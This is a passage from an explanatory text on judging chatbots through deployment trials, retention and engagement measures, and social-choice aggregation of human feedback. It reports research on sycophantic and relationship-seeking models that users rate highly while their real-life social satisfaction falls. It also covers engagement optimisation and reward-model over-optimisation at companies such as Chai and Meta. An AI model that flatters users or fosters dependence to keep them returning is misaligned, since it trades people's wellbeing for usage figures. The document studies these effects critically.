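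The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, how much people socialised, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive and harmful use. They first reported that voice users fared somewhat better than text users. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effects of any of the assigned conditions. People did spend longer with the engaging voice, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. A trial that measured only time spent would therefore have rated the engaging voice above text, even though it was no better on any of the four outcomes.

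People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes on average, whichever version they had. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and not the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but people who are having a bad month may also turn to a chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the average changes in participants. For instance, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this.

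Later trials changed the model's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to bond. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to make it seek relationships more or less. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

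The table compares the versions that sought relationships with those that avoided them, averaged over the study or measured at its end.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable they found it (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful they found it (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
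| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

People found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate it would have disappeared after about twelve more sessions, but the study ended before then. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

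People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Their sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person will show this pattern. These people may keep coming back to a model they rate lower and lower.

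However, people's ratings won't always reveal a problem, even in a longer trial. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Over three weeks, those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

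Participants who had the sycophantic version found it more helpful throughout than the other two groups found theirs, and felt better after talking to it. They felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. Yet by the end they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had the neutral version, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the difference arose because the AI came to seem nearly as understanding as the people in their lives.

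The loss of satisfaction was small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral versions did not differ significantly on two of the main measures, how well participants felt other people understood them and how open they were to being wrong. Still, a company that looked only at ratings would have launched the sycophantic model.

A quick test would have led to the same choice. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions for three exchanges each and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than those who chose the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

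Emotional conversations with AI don't always leave people worse off. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support students' wellbeing. Students given the app fared slightly better on loneliness and belonging than the comparison group. Trials that measure such outcomes can reveal both benefits and harms that people's ratings of a chatbot would miss.

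### Can users tell whether a model helps them?

These studies still rely on self-reports. That is reasonable for loneliness, which is a feeling, but people can be wrong about what a model has done for them. The research institute METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

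METR (2026) recounts that tasks took developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to the blogger Dubach, they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

This could happen because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. They have to guess, and work that feels easier may also seem quicker. Users in a deployment trial are in a similar position because each gets only one model. They can reliably say whether they enjoyed using it, but measuring their time and comparing the groups is a better way to find out whether it saved them time than asking them.

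The 2025 slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

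METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds people up.

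The newer results don't show that developers have become better at judging their own speed, and METR still warns that developers' estimates can be quite unreliable. ClawdBytes (2026) summarises METR's May 2026 survey of tech workers and reports METR's advice that companies consider getting estimates from managers or dedicated productivity researchers as well as from the workers themselves.

METR has also considered a design closer to a deployment trial, in which each developer uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to sign up, and METR expects such a trial to be worse at detecting effects. A company testing two versions of a chatbot has an easier job, since it doesn't have to ask anyone to give up AI.

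## Using return visits as a verdict on a model

A developer can check whether people keep coming back to a model instead of asking them whether it helps. People who return have tried the model on their own problems for days or weeks, so they know things about it that an annotator reading sample answers doesn't. One disappointing answer rarely decides whether they stay. The developer also doesn't have to pay annotators or decide in advance which qualities matter. For instance, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, found that making a chatbot one second slower, a delay that an annotator comparing finished replies would never have noticed, shortened conversations by 3%.

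### What the measures count

Irvine and colleagues define day-30 retention as the share of users who talk to the chatbot on the 30th day after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start on 1 March and 80 of them use it on 31 March, day-30 retention is 8%. This figure depends on both how many people still use the chatbot and how often they use it. It would be about 8% whether 80 people used the chatbot every day or 200 people each used it two days in five. It also doesn't show why people left. Someone who wanted help with job applications, for example, may have left because they found a job.

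Conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a session. A developer can measure it within hours, but a conversation may run long because it is absorbing or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the question.

Engagement is a looser term for how much people use a product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) split it into two measures in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots. Breadth is the average share of the trial's time periods, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can rise even when nobody is talking more. Suppose half of a chatbot's users send 2 messages a week and half send 20, for an average of 11. If a new model makes the light users quit, the average among the rest is 20, but breadth falls, so a developer needs to look at both measures.

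### Chai's experiments

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company wanted users to stay, but retention takes a month to measure, and each user in the trial has to keep the same chatbot throughout. Irvine and colleagues therefore looked in the chat logs for three signs that a user had liked a particular reply: the user kept talking, didn't ask the chatbot to regenerate the reply, or gave it a high star rating.

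They trained small reward models to predict these signs from a reply and the conversation before it. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot itself, based on an open model called GPT-J, didn't change. Choosing the best of four applies little optimisation pressure, because it can make any given reply at most four times as likely.

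Chai first compared conversation lengths in short trials. It then tested the most promising versions for 30 days on groups of at least 10,000 new users. Irvine and colleagues report that their approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. These are relative changes, so a 30% gain would raise retention from 10% to 13%.

One 30-day trial compared three reward models. The table shows how each changed users' behaviour, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

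| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have picked it. The exact gaps in retention are uncertain because the figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

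Chai wanted to improve retention, which is a property of the whole policy, but it trained its reward models on labels for single replies. It used day-30 retention only to compare finished systems. The labels also handled credit assignment by assumption. The version that worked best counted the last two replies before a user stopped talking as failures, even if the user stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a bus arriving.

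Chai's next method combined replies from different models in one conversation. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) picked one of three fairly small models at random to write each reply. Each model could read the whole conversation, including the others' replies. Chai gave the blend, its three components and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 to separate groups of thousands of users. After 20 days, the blend had higher retention and engagement than any of the others.

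Comparisons of single replies would not have predicted this, because at any given point in a conversation the blend's average score is the average of the three models' scores, so it can't beat the best of the three. Its advantage presumably came from the conversation as a whole, and Lu and colleagues credit the greater diversity of its replies. Vicuna, one of the three models, kept fewer users than the blend at first but then lost them more slowly, so it might have caught up in a longer trial.

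### Retention and engagement at Meta and Slingshot

Meta followed a similar plan with more optimisation pressure. Nie and colleagues describe how the company developed chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained reward models on their choices. It then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot, one reply at a time. Meta also selected training examples partly by predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

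Meta tested eight new versions of a model on the public between July 2024 and April 2025, comparing each with the existing version for seven days. Seven of the eight raised both breadth and depth, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

The exception was version 12. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the normal 50% to 65%. But on prompts from internal testers, its replies won only 43.7% of the time, and in the trial depth fell by 2.9% while breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised against the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. In this case, a week of data on real users' behaviour revealed a mistake that optimising for single-reply scores had contributed to.

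Slingshot AI uses retention more directly to improve Ash, its mental-health chatbot. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents study recent conversations and write up to three new system prompts, which clinicians review. The company then tests the current prompt and the new ones on different users for about 48 hours. It adopts the new prompt that brings the most people back the next day, if that prompt beats the current one and does no worse on tests of safety and sycophancy. Each system prompt affects all of Ash's replies, so the company is choosing between whole policies, and it doesn't need a reward model for single replies.

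Over eight rounds, the measured gains in next-day retention multiplied to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the real gain was 13.2%, because picking the best result from a noisy comparison favours prompts whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose that in every round three new prompts are no better than the old one, and chance gives each measured difference an independent error of about 2%. If the company adopts the best-scoring prompt whenever it seems to beat the old one, it will record an average gain of about 1.8% per round, or about 15% over eight rounds, although retention has not improved.

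Retention is an odd measure for a mental-health service, since someone who recovers may not need to return. Zhu and colleagues say the outcomes they ultimately care about, such as changes in symptoms, are hard to measure and take too long to appear. Questionnaires burden users, and many people stop answering them. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study of Ash in which depression scores improved more among people who used it more.

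The month-long study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT found the opposite pattern. Both that result and the one for Ash are only correlations, and people who are recovering may have more energy to keep using Ash.

### Coming back to something you would not choose

The main objection to judging a model by retention is that people don't always do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

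Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, who consume a series of items such as posts or videos. For a chatbot, the items could be replies. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item it wants is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. As long as the user visits at all, the expected results of a session are

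items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the overrun. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With a product that has no pull on the impulsive self (p = 0), the user consumes five items and gains 5. With a product for which p = 0.8, the user consumes nine items and gains only 1. The second product would score higher in a trial that measured session length.

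Sessions can also be too long without any impulse. The user of a long-winded product with v = 1.4, q = 0.9 and p = 0 consumes ten items for a benefit of 4, compared with five items and a benefit of 5 for the first product. A chatbot that spreads one answer over several messages might have this effect.

In this model, return visits are a better signal than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit and takes the overrun into account. If p were 0.9, the expected benefit would be −4 and the user would stay away. Even at p = 0.8, someone whose time is worth slightly more (W = 1.2) would return only to the first product, which still gives them 4, while the second gives them −0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms track how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

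This defence of retention fails if impulse also starts the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss how people come across media embedded in other platforms without deciding to look for it. A notification, or a chatbot inside a messaging app, might work the same way.

They leave habits to future work, but a simple extension of their model shows how habits could affect a trial. Suppose 100 people try each of the first two products. On day 30, 40 of the first product's users want to use it and do. Only 25 of the second product's users want to use it, but another 25 open it out of habit. Retention is 40% for the first product and 50% for the second, so a trial would favour the second.

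With the original value of W = 1, the 40 visits to the first product bring a total benefit of 40 × 5 = 200. The 25 wanted visits to the second bring 25 × 1 = 25. If an unwanted visit consists only of the four-item overrun, its benefit is −4, so the other 25 visits bring −100. The second product keeps more users, but its total benefit to them is −75.

### Evidence from Twitter

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict among 806 Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting reactions such as replies and retweets. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend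 more time on the site.

Participants saw the two sets mixed together and rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and made people feel worse about their political opponents.

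Before the study, Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's tweets would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms on retention and that people return to things that make them feel good. Participants did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Only some of this carries over to chatbots. Twitter's algorithm predicted reactions to single tweets, which makes it more like Chai's reward model than a retention trial. It also chose among posts by other people, while a chatbot responds to what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can usually tell whether it works. The comparison is probably closest for companion chatbots, whose users often have no task to finish. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, came to want the AI more while liking it less.

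### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

In a post titled *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks how regularly people return, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

This agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model, in which a visit reveals more than a long session. But their model assumes that people come back because the product is useful. Users were also more likely to come back to HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew.

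Return visits used to matter less at OpenAI. According to the New York Times article in the Khaleej Times, the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts considered it safer, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

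The unhappy users may have had good reason to be unhappy, because a colder model can be worse at comforting people or helping them think. But the number of daily users can't show whether people missed that help or missed being agreed with.

The target shows that OpenAI still had a commercial reason to care about return visits after HH. It doesn't directly contradict the August post, in which OpenAI rejected time spent as the measure of success but never promised to ignore engagement. Meta doesn't make the same distinction. Nie and colleagues say they optimise its chatbots for engagement, subject to safety checks.

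### Asking people later

A developer could ask everyone in a trial, including those who left, whether their time with the model was worthwhile. Waiting a month to ask would give the novelty time to wear off. But few people answer surveys. If 500 people in each group reply, and about 70% of them are satisfied, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the developer would probably fail to detect a real difference of 2 points.

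Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn when to trust engagement. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to make people less satisfied, the company should rely less on session length. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the example above, users of the second product want five items and consume nine. But the company shouldn't simply minimise this kind of regret, because it would be zero if nobody used the product.

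Reminders to take a break could provide similar evidence. OpenAI started showing them during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a break gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people stop as soon as they see the reminder, impulse was probably keeping them there.

Milli and colleagues simulated one fix by taking the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's algorithm had chosen. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the selection became much less hostile without showing people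 more tweets from their own side. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading, so the simulation doesn't show how they would have felt a month later.

Delayed ratings wouldn't catch every problem. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial kept rating the sycophantic chatbot highly for three weeks, even though it appeared to harm their social lives. Checking whether users reach their goals may be a more reliable test. Students could tell the model in September that they want to pass a statistics exam, and the developer could compare the groups' exam results in January. OpenAI said in its August post that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but didn't explain how.

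Measures of wellbeing can be too insensitive to decide between models. In Kirk and colleagues' study, they showed no difference after a month between users of relationship-seeking chatbots and users of the others. Relationship-seeking chatbots may do no harm, or the harm may take longer to appear. Finding out would require keeping some users on the old version for many months. Slingshot has no such group, because its policy forbids leaving users on a prompt that Slingshot strongly believes is worse.

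In the meantime, a company can use retention only to choose among versions that pass its safety tests, as Slingshot does. This protects users only from harms the company has thought to test for, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released HH.

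## Combining verdicts across cases and people

Retention counts people, while a thumbs-up rate counts answers. A developer who switches between them may get a different winner even if nobody has changed their mind, because the two measures combine people's preferences differently.

### Winning every kind of prompt and losing overall

Suppose a developer compares two models, X and Y, on coding, writing and advice, and every user cares equally about all three. The table shows which model each group of users prefers.

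| Share of users | Coding | Writing | Advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | X | X | X | X |
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |

Policy X beats policy Y by 60% to 40% on coding, on writing and on advice. Yet 60% of users prefer Y overall, because Y is better for each of them on two of the three. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorsky. In an election, a party can win even though most voters disagree with it on every issue.

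A developer who asks people to judge single answers would pick X, while one who asks the same people to judge whole models would pick Y, even though nobody has made a mistake.

The strength of people's preferences can settle which model does more good. Suppose all preferences are equally strong, and a person gains one point for each kind of prompt on which they get the model they prefer. Each of the 40 people in the largest group is 3 points better off with X, and each of the other 60 is 1 point worse off. The total is 40 × 3 − 60 × 1 = 60 points in favour of X. The vote on whole models doesn't reflect this because it counts a 3–0 preference the same as a 2–1 preference.

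Now suppose that people in the three smaller groups care more about the prompts where they prefer Y, and that each of those is worth s points to them. The total in favour of X becomes

40 × 3 + 60 × (1 − 2s) = 180 − 120s

Y does more good once s is above 1.5. Clicks on single answers don't reveal s. People take s into account when they choose between whole models, but only to weigh their own prompts against each other, and each person's vote still counts equally. A deployment trial that averages satisfaction ratings comes closer to measuring the total good, as long as people use the rating scale in similar ways.

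The vote on whole models has other advantages. If everyone has to use the same model, an equal say in choosing it may matter more than the largest total benefit. People may also care about how a model's answers fit together, as with the two campaign speeches, and adding up separate verdicts on coding, writing and advice would leave that out.

The paradox also affects developers who improve a model in small steps. Suppose a developer starts with Y and replaces its coding behaviour with X's, then its writing, then its advice. Each change wins a vote by 60% to 40%. After the third change the model is identical to X, but 60% of users prefer Y. OpenAI also tested its changes to GPT-4o separately, and it suspects that they did more harm in combination. In the example of X and Y, the changes don't affect each other, but testing them one at a time still leads to a model that most users like less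 than the original.

### Which prompts and which people

An average over prompts depends on the mix. Suppose users prefer model A to model B for 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of advice prompts. If half the prompts are about coding, A wins overall:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

If a fifth of them are, A loses:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

A different policy wins when coding makes up a third of the prompts. In live traffic, people ask more often for things the current model already does well, so using that mix isn't neutral. It also gives a question about a drug overdose the same weight as a request for a limerick.

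*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about how sources of training data are weighted. Giving one source slightly more weight changes the trained model, which may make people better or worse off on average. RLHF guarantees only that these effects cancel out across all the sources. With the best possible weights, every source's effect would be zero, because otherwise the developer could help people by adjusting the weights.

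Heavy users have a large influence on any measure that counts answers. Suppose 10 users each send 50 prompts a day and prefer X, while 90 users each send 2 and prefer Y. X wins 74% of the comparisons, although 90% of the users prefer Y. Heavy users have more at stake, so there is a case for giving them more weight. But some light users may send few prompts because the model isn't much good at what they need.

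People who have already left have no influence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like short answers and 400 like long ones. The developer launches a model that gives short answers, and half of the 400 leave. In the next trial, 75% of users will prefer short answers, up from 60%, though nobody's taste has changed. Counting everyone in the group they started in doesn't correct this, because these people left before the trial began.

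A model can affect people who never use it, such as a user's colleagues who read its reports. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest starting from everyone an AI system will affect and asking a representative sample of them, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They add that, unlike a democratic election, the process could give some evaluators more weight, for example because they have more experience.

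An overall verdict can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that in one month a new model saves 9,990 people an hour each but gives 10 people bad legal advice, and each of those 10 loses 100 hours. The average user gains 0.9 hours. If the 10 people each lost 1,000 hours instead, the average would turn slightly negative, but a vote would still favour the new model by 9,990 to 10. A vote is even worse than an average at detecting this kind of harm. If the developer thinks small benefits to many people can't make up for such harm, the simplest remedy is to set a maximum rate for it and compare only the models that stay below that rate.

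### Disagreement that looks like indifference

When annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all find the answers about equally good, or each half may strongly prefer a different answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Standard training treats disagreement as noise around a view that everyone shares. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 99–1 split.

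The difference matters to anyone who cares about how benefits are shared. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, so both average 2. Someone who wants broad approval might use Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. For one person from each half, the first answer scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 3 × 1 = 3.

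Asking each person to compare replies to two prompts helps distinguish indifference from opposing tastes. Suppose annotators split evenly between formal and casual replies. If they are indifferent, someone who picks the formal reply to one prompt will pick the formal reply to the next about half the time. If they have strong and opposite tastes, the same person will pick it nearly every time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Someone who judges many of a model's answers, or uses it for a month, also provides this information, but the developer loses it by pooling the judgments without recording who made them.

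RLHF combines conflicting judgments with a rule close to one Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics say this rewards blandness.

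Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are compared. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B, so A wins. The developer adds a third candidate, a near copy of B that everyone thinks is slightly worse than B. B now beats A 40% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, for an average score of 70%. A still beats each of them 60% of the time, so its score is 60% and B wins. A developer comparing several candidates from the same training run could easily include such near copies.

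Real reward models can do worse than this, because a single set of parameters has to fit every comparison at once. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind of reward model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Training finds the best overall fit to the comparisons, which may mean ranking that pair wrongly to fit the others better.

### When every model loses to another

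Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Here the options are models A, B and C.

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle. The upgrades that turned Y into X are another example, since a majority supports every step and also supports going back from X to Y.

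When there is a cycle, the winner depends on the voting rule. Borda's rule picks C. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and then picks A. The ranked-pairs rule ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, A's win over B, and picks B. A reward model can't represent the cycle because it gives each option a number, and numbers always have a consistent order.

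Another solution is a maximal lottery, which chooses a model at random using probabilities that no single model or other lottery can beat on average. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against A, the lottery wins by 7 votes if it draws C and loses by 1 if it draws B, so it breaks even when 7r = q. Against B, it wins by 1 if it draws A and loses by 3 if it draws C, so it breaks even when p = 3r. The ratio p:q:r is therefore 3:7:1, which gives probabilities of about 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C. C is the least likely to be chosen, even though it wins under Borda's rule.

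If one model beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the near-copy example, A would still win. Exact copies never affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that slightly different copies sometimes can.

A developer could run such a lottery by giving each user one model at random and letting them keep it, so that they can learn what it does well. But some users would get the model they like least. The lottery also gives every vote equal weight, regardless of how strongly people feel.

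Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. It scores one policy against another by how often people prefer its answers, and looks for the policy whose lowest score against any other policy is highest. In practice, training compares the model's answers with those of other versions of itself, and the model gradually improves. With the usual KL penalty, there is exactly one solution.

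Although this method compares policies, people judge single answers, so the model that always says 7 would still tie with the one that picks digits at random. The lottery over A, B and C used people's rankings of whole models, so those rankings could reflect variety or even-handedness.

### Treating policies as points in a space

Rankings and lotteries are easy to work with when there are only three candidates. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, ask how people could choose among all possible policies. Even in their small test environment, an agent can face 243 situations and choose among 6 actions in each, which makes about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, not counting those that involve chance.

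Adding up everyone's rewards would avoid counting policies, but the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards. If someone's rewards all double, their ranking of policies stays the same but their influence on the total doubles. Alamdari and colleagues therefore want a method that uses only people's rankings.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the agent spends in each situation taking each action. The possible points form a flat-sided shape called the occupancy polytope. For a model that answers one question in one of three ways, the coordinates are the three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. A person's average reward from a policy is the sum of each coordinate times that person's reward for the corresponding situation and action.

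Volume then replaces counting, so a person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies they like less. Suppose someone objects to the first of the three answers and doesn't mind which of the others the model gives. They prefer a policy that gives the first answer a third of the time to every policy that gives it more often. Those worse policies form a triangle with sides two-thirds as long as the full triangle's, so they take up (2/3)² = 4/9 of its area, and the person prefers the policy to about 44% of the alternatives.

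With ranks defined this way, Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules from voting theory.

| Rule | What it looks for | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group can block. A group with 30% of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer the same 70% or slightly more of the alternatives | Such a policy always exists, and a computer can find one efficiently |
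| Quantile fairness | The policy whose lowest rank from anyone is as high as possible | Everyone can always have a policy they prefer to at least 37% of the alternatives, and a computer can find the best one efficiently |
| Approval | The policy that the most people rank above a set threshold | Easy for thresholds up to 37%, NP-hard above 87.5% |
| Plurality | The policy that is the favourite of the most people | NP-hard even to approximate well |
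| Borda | The policy with the highest total of everyone's ranks | Difficulty unknown. The best policy for quantile fairness achieves at least 37% of the highest possible total |

NP-hard problems have no known method that is fast in every case. The efficient methods also rely on volume estimates, which a computer can make by random sampling.

The 37% figure is 1/e and comes from a theorem about the centre of gravity of such solids. For the three answers, the guarantee is slightly better at 44%. If three people each object to a different answer, the fairest policy gives each answer a third of the time. No policy can do better for all of them, because every policy gives some answer at least a third of the time.

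In the experiments, a simulated agent monitored five warehouses for ten simulated people, who cared about different warehouses. Alamdari and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.06 for quantile fairness and 0.10 for Borda, compared with 0.20 for adding up rewards and 0.21 for maximising the lowest reward. The researchers had multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, and such differences in scale distort the results of the last two methods.

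Ignoring such differences is an advantage if they come only from how the developer measured people's rewards. But if one person really does have ten times as much to lose, the method discards the information that would settle the Ostrogorski paradox.

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the developer knows each person's reward function accurately. They mention inferring it from the person's behavior, but for a chatbot that inference would be most of the difficulty. A fixed reward for each situation and action also can't represent a preference for a fair coin. And nearly all possible language model policies produce gibberish, so a guarantee that everyone prefers the chosen policy to 37% of them would mean very little. The researchers say the approach needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions.

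### What is lost by asking only for comparisons

Developers don't know people's reward functions, so they ask for comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this costs. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and define distortion as

distortion = highest average utility possible / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the benefit they might have had. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the two utilities multiplied by a number λ. The larger λ is, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer.

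Suppose λ = 5, and a fifth of people value one particular answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. In a comparison between the special answer and another one, the minority pick the special answer 99% of the time and the majority pick it 38% of the time, so overall it wins

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%

The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The comparisons still look like indifference, because someone who cares ten times as much doesn't choose ten times as reliably. If there are a hundred answers and every comparison is a tie, no method can identify the special one, and people will probably get an answer that is 2.5 times worse on average.

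Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(λ/2) × (1 + exp(−λ)) / (1 − exp(−λ))

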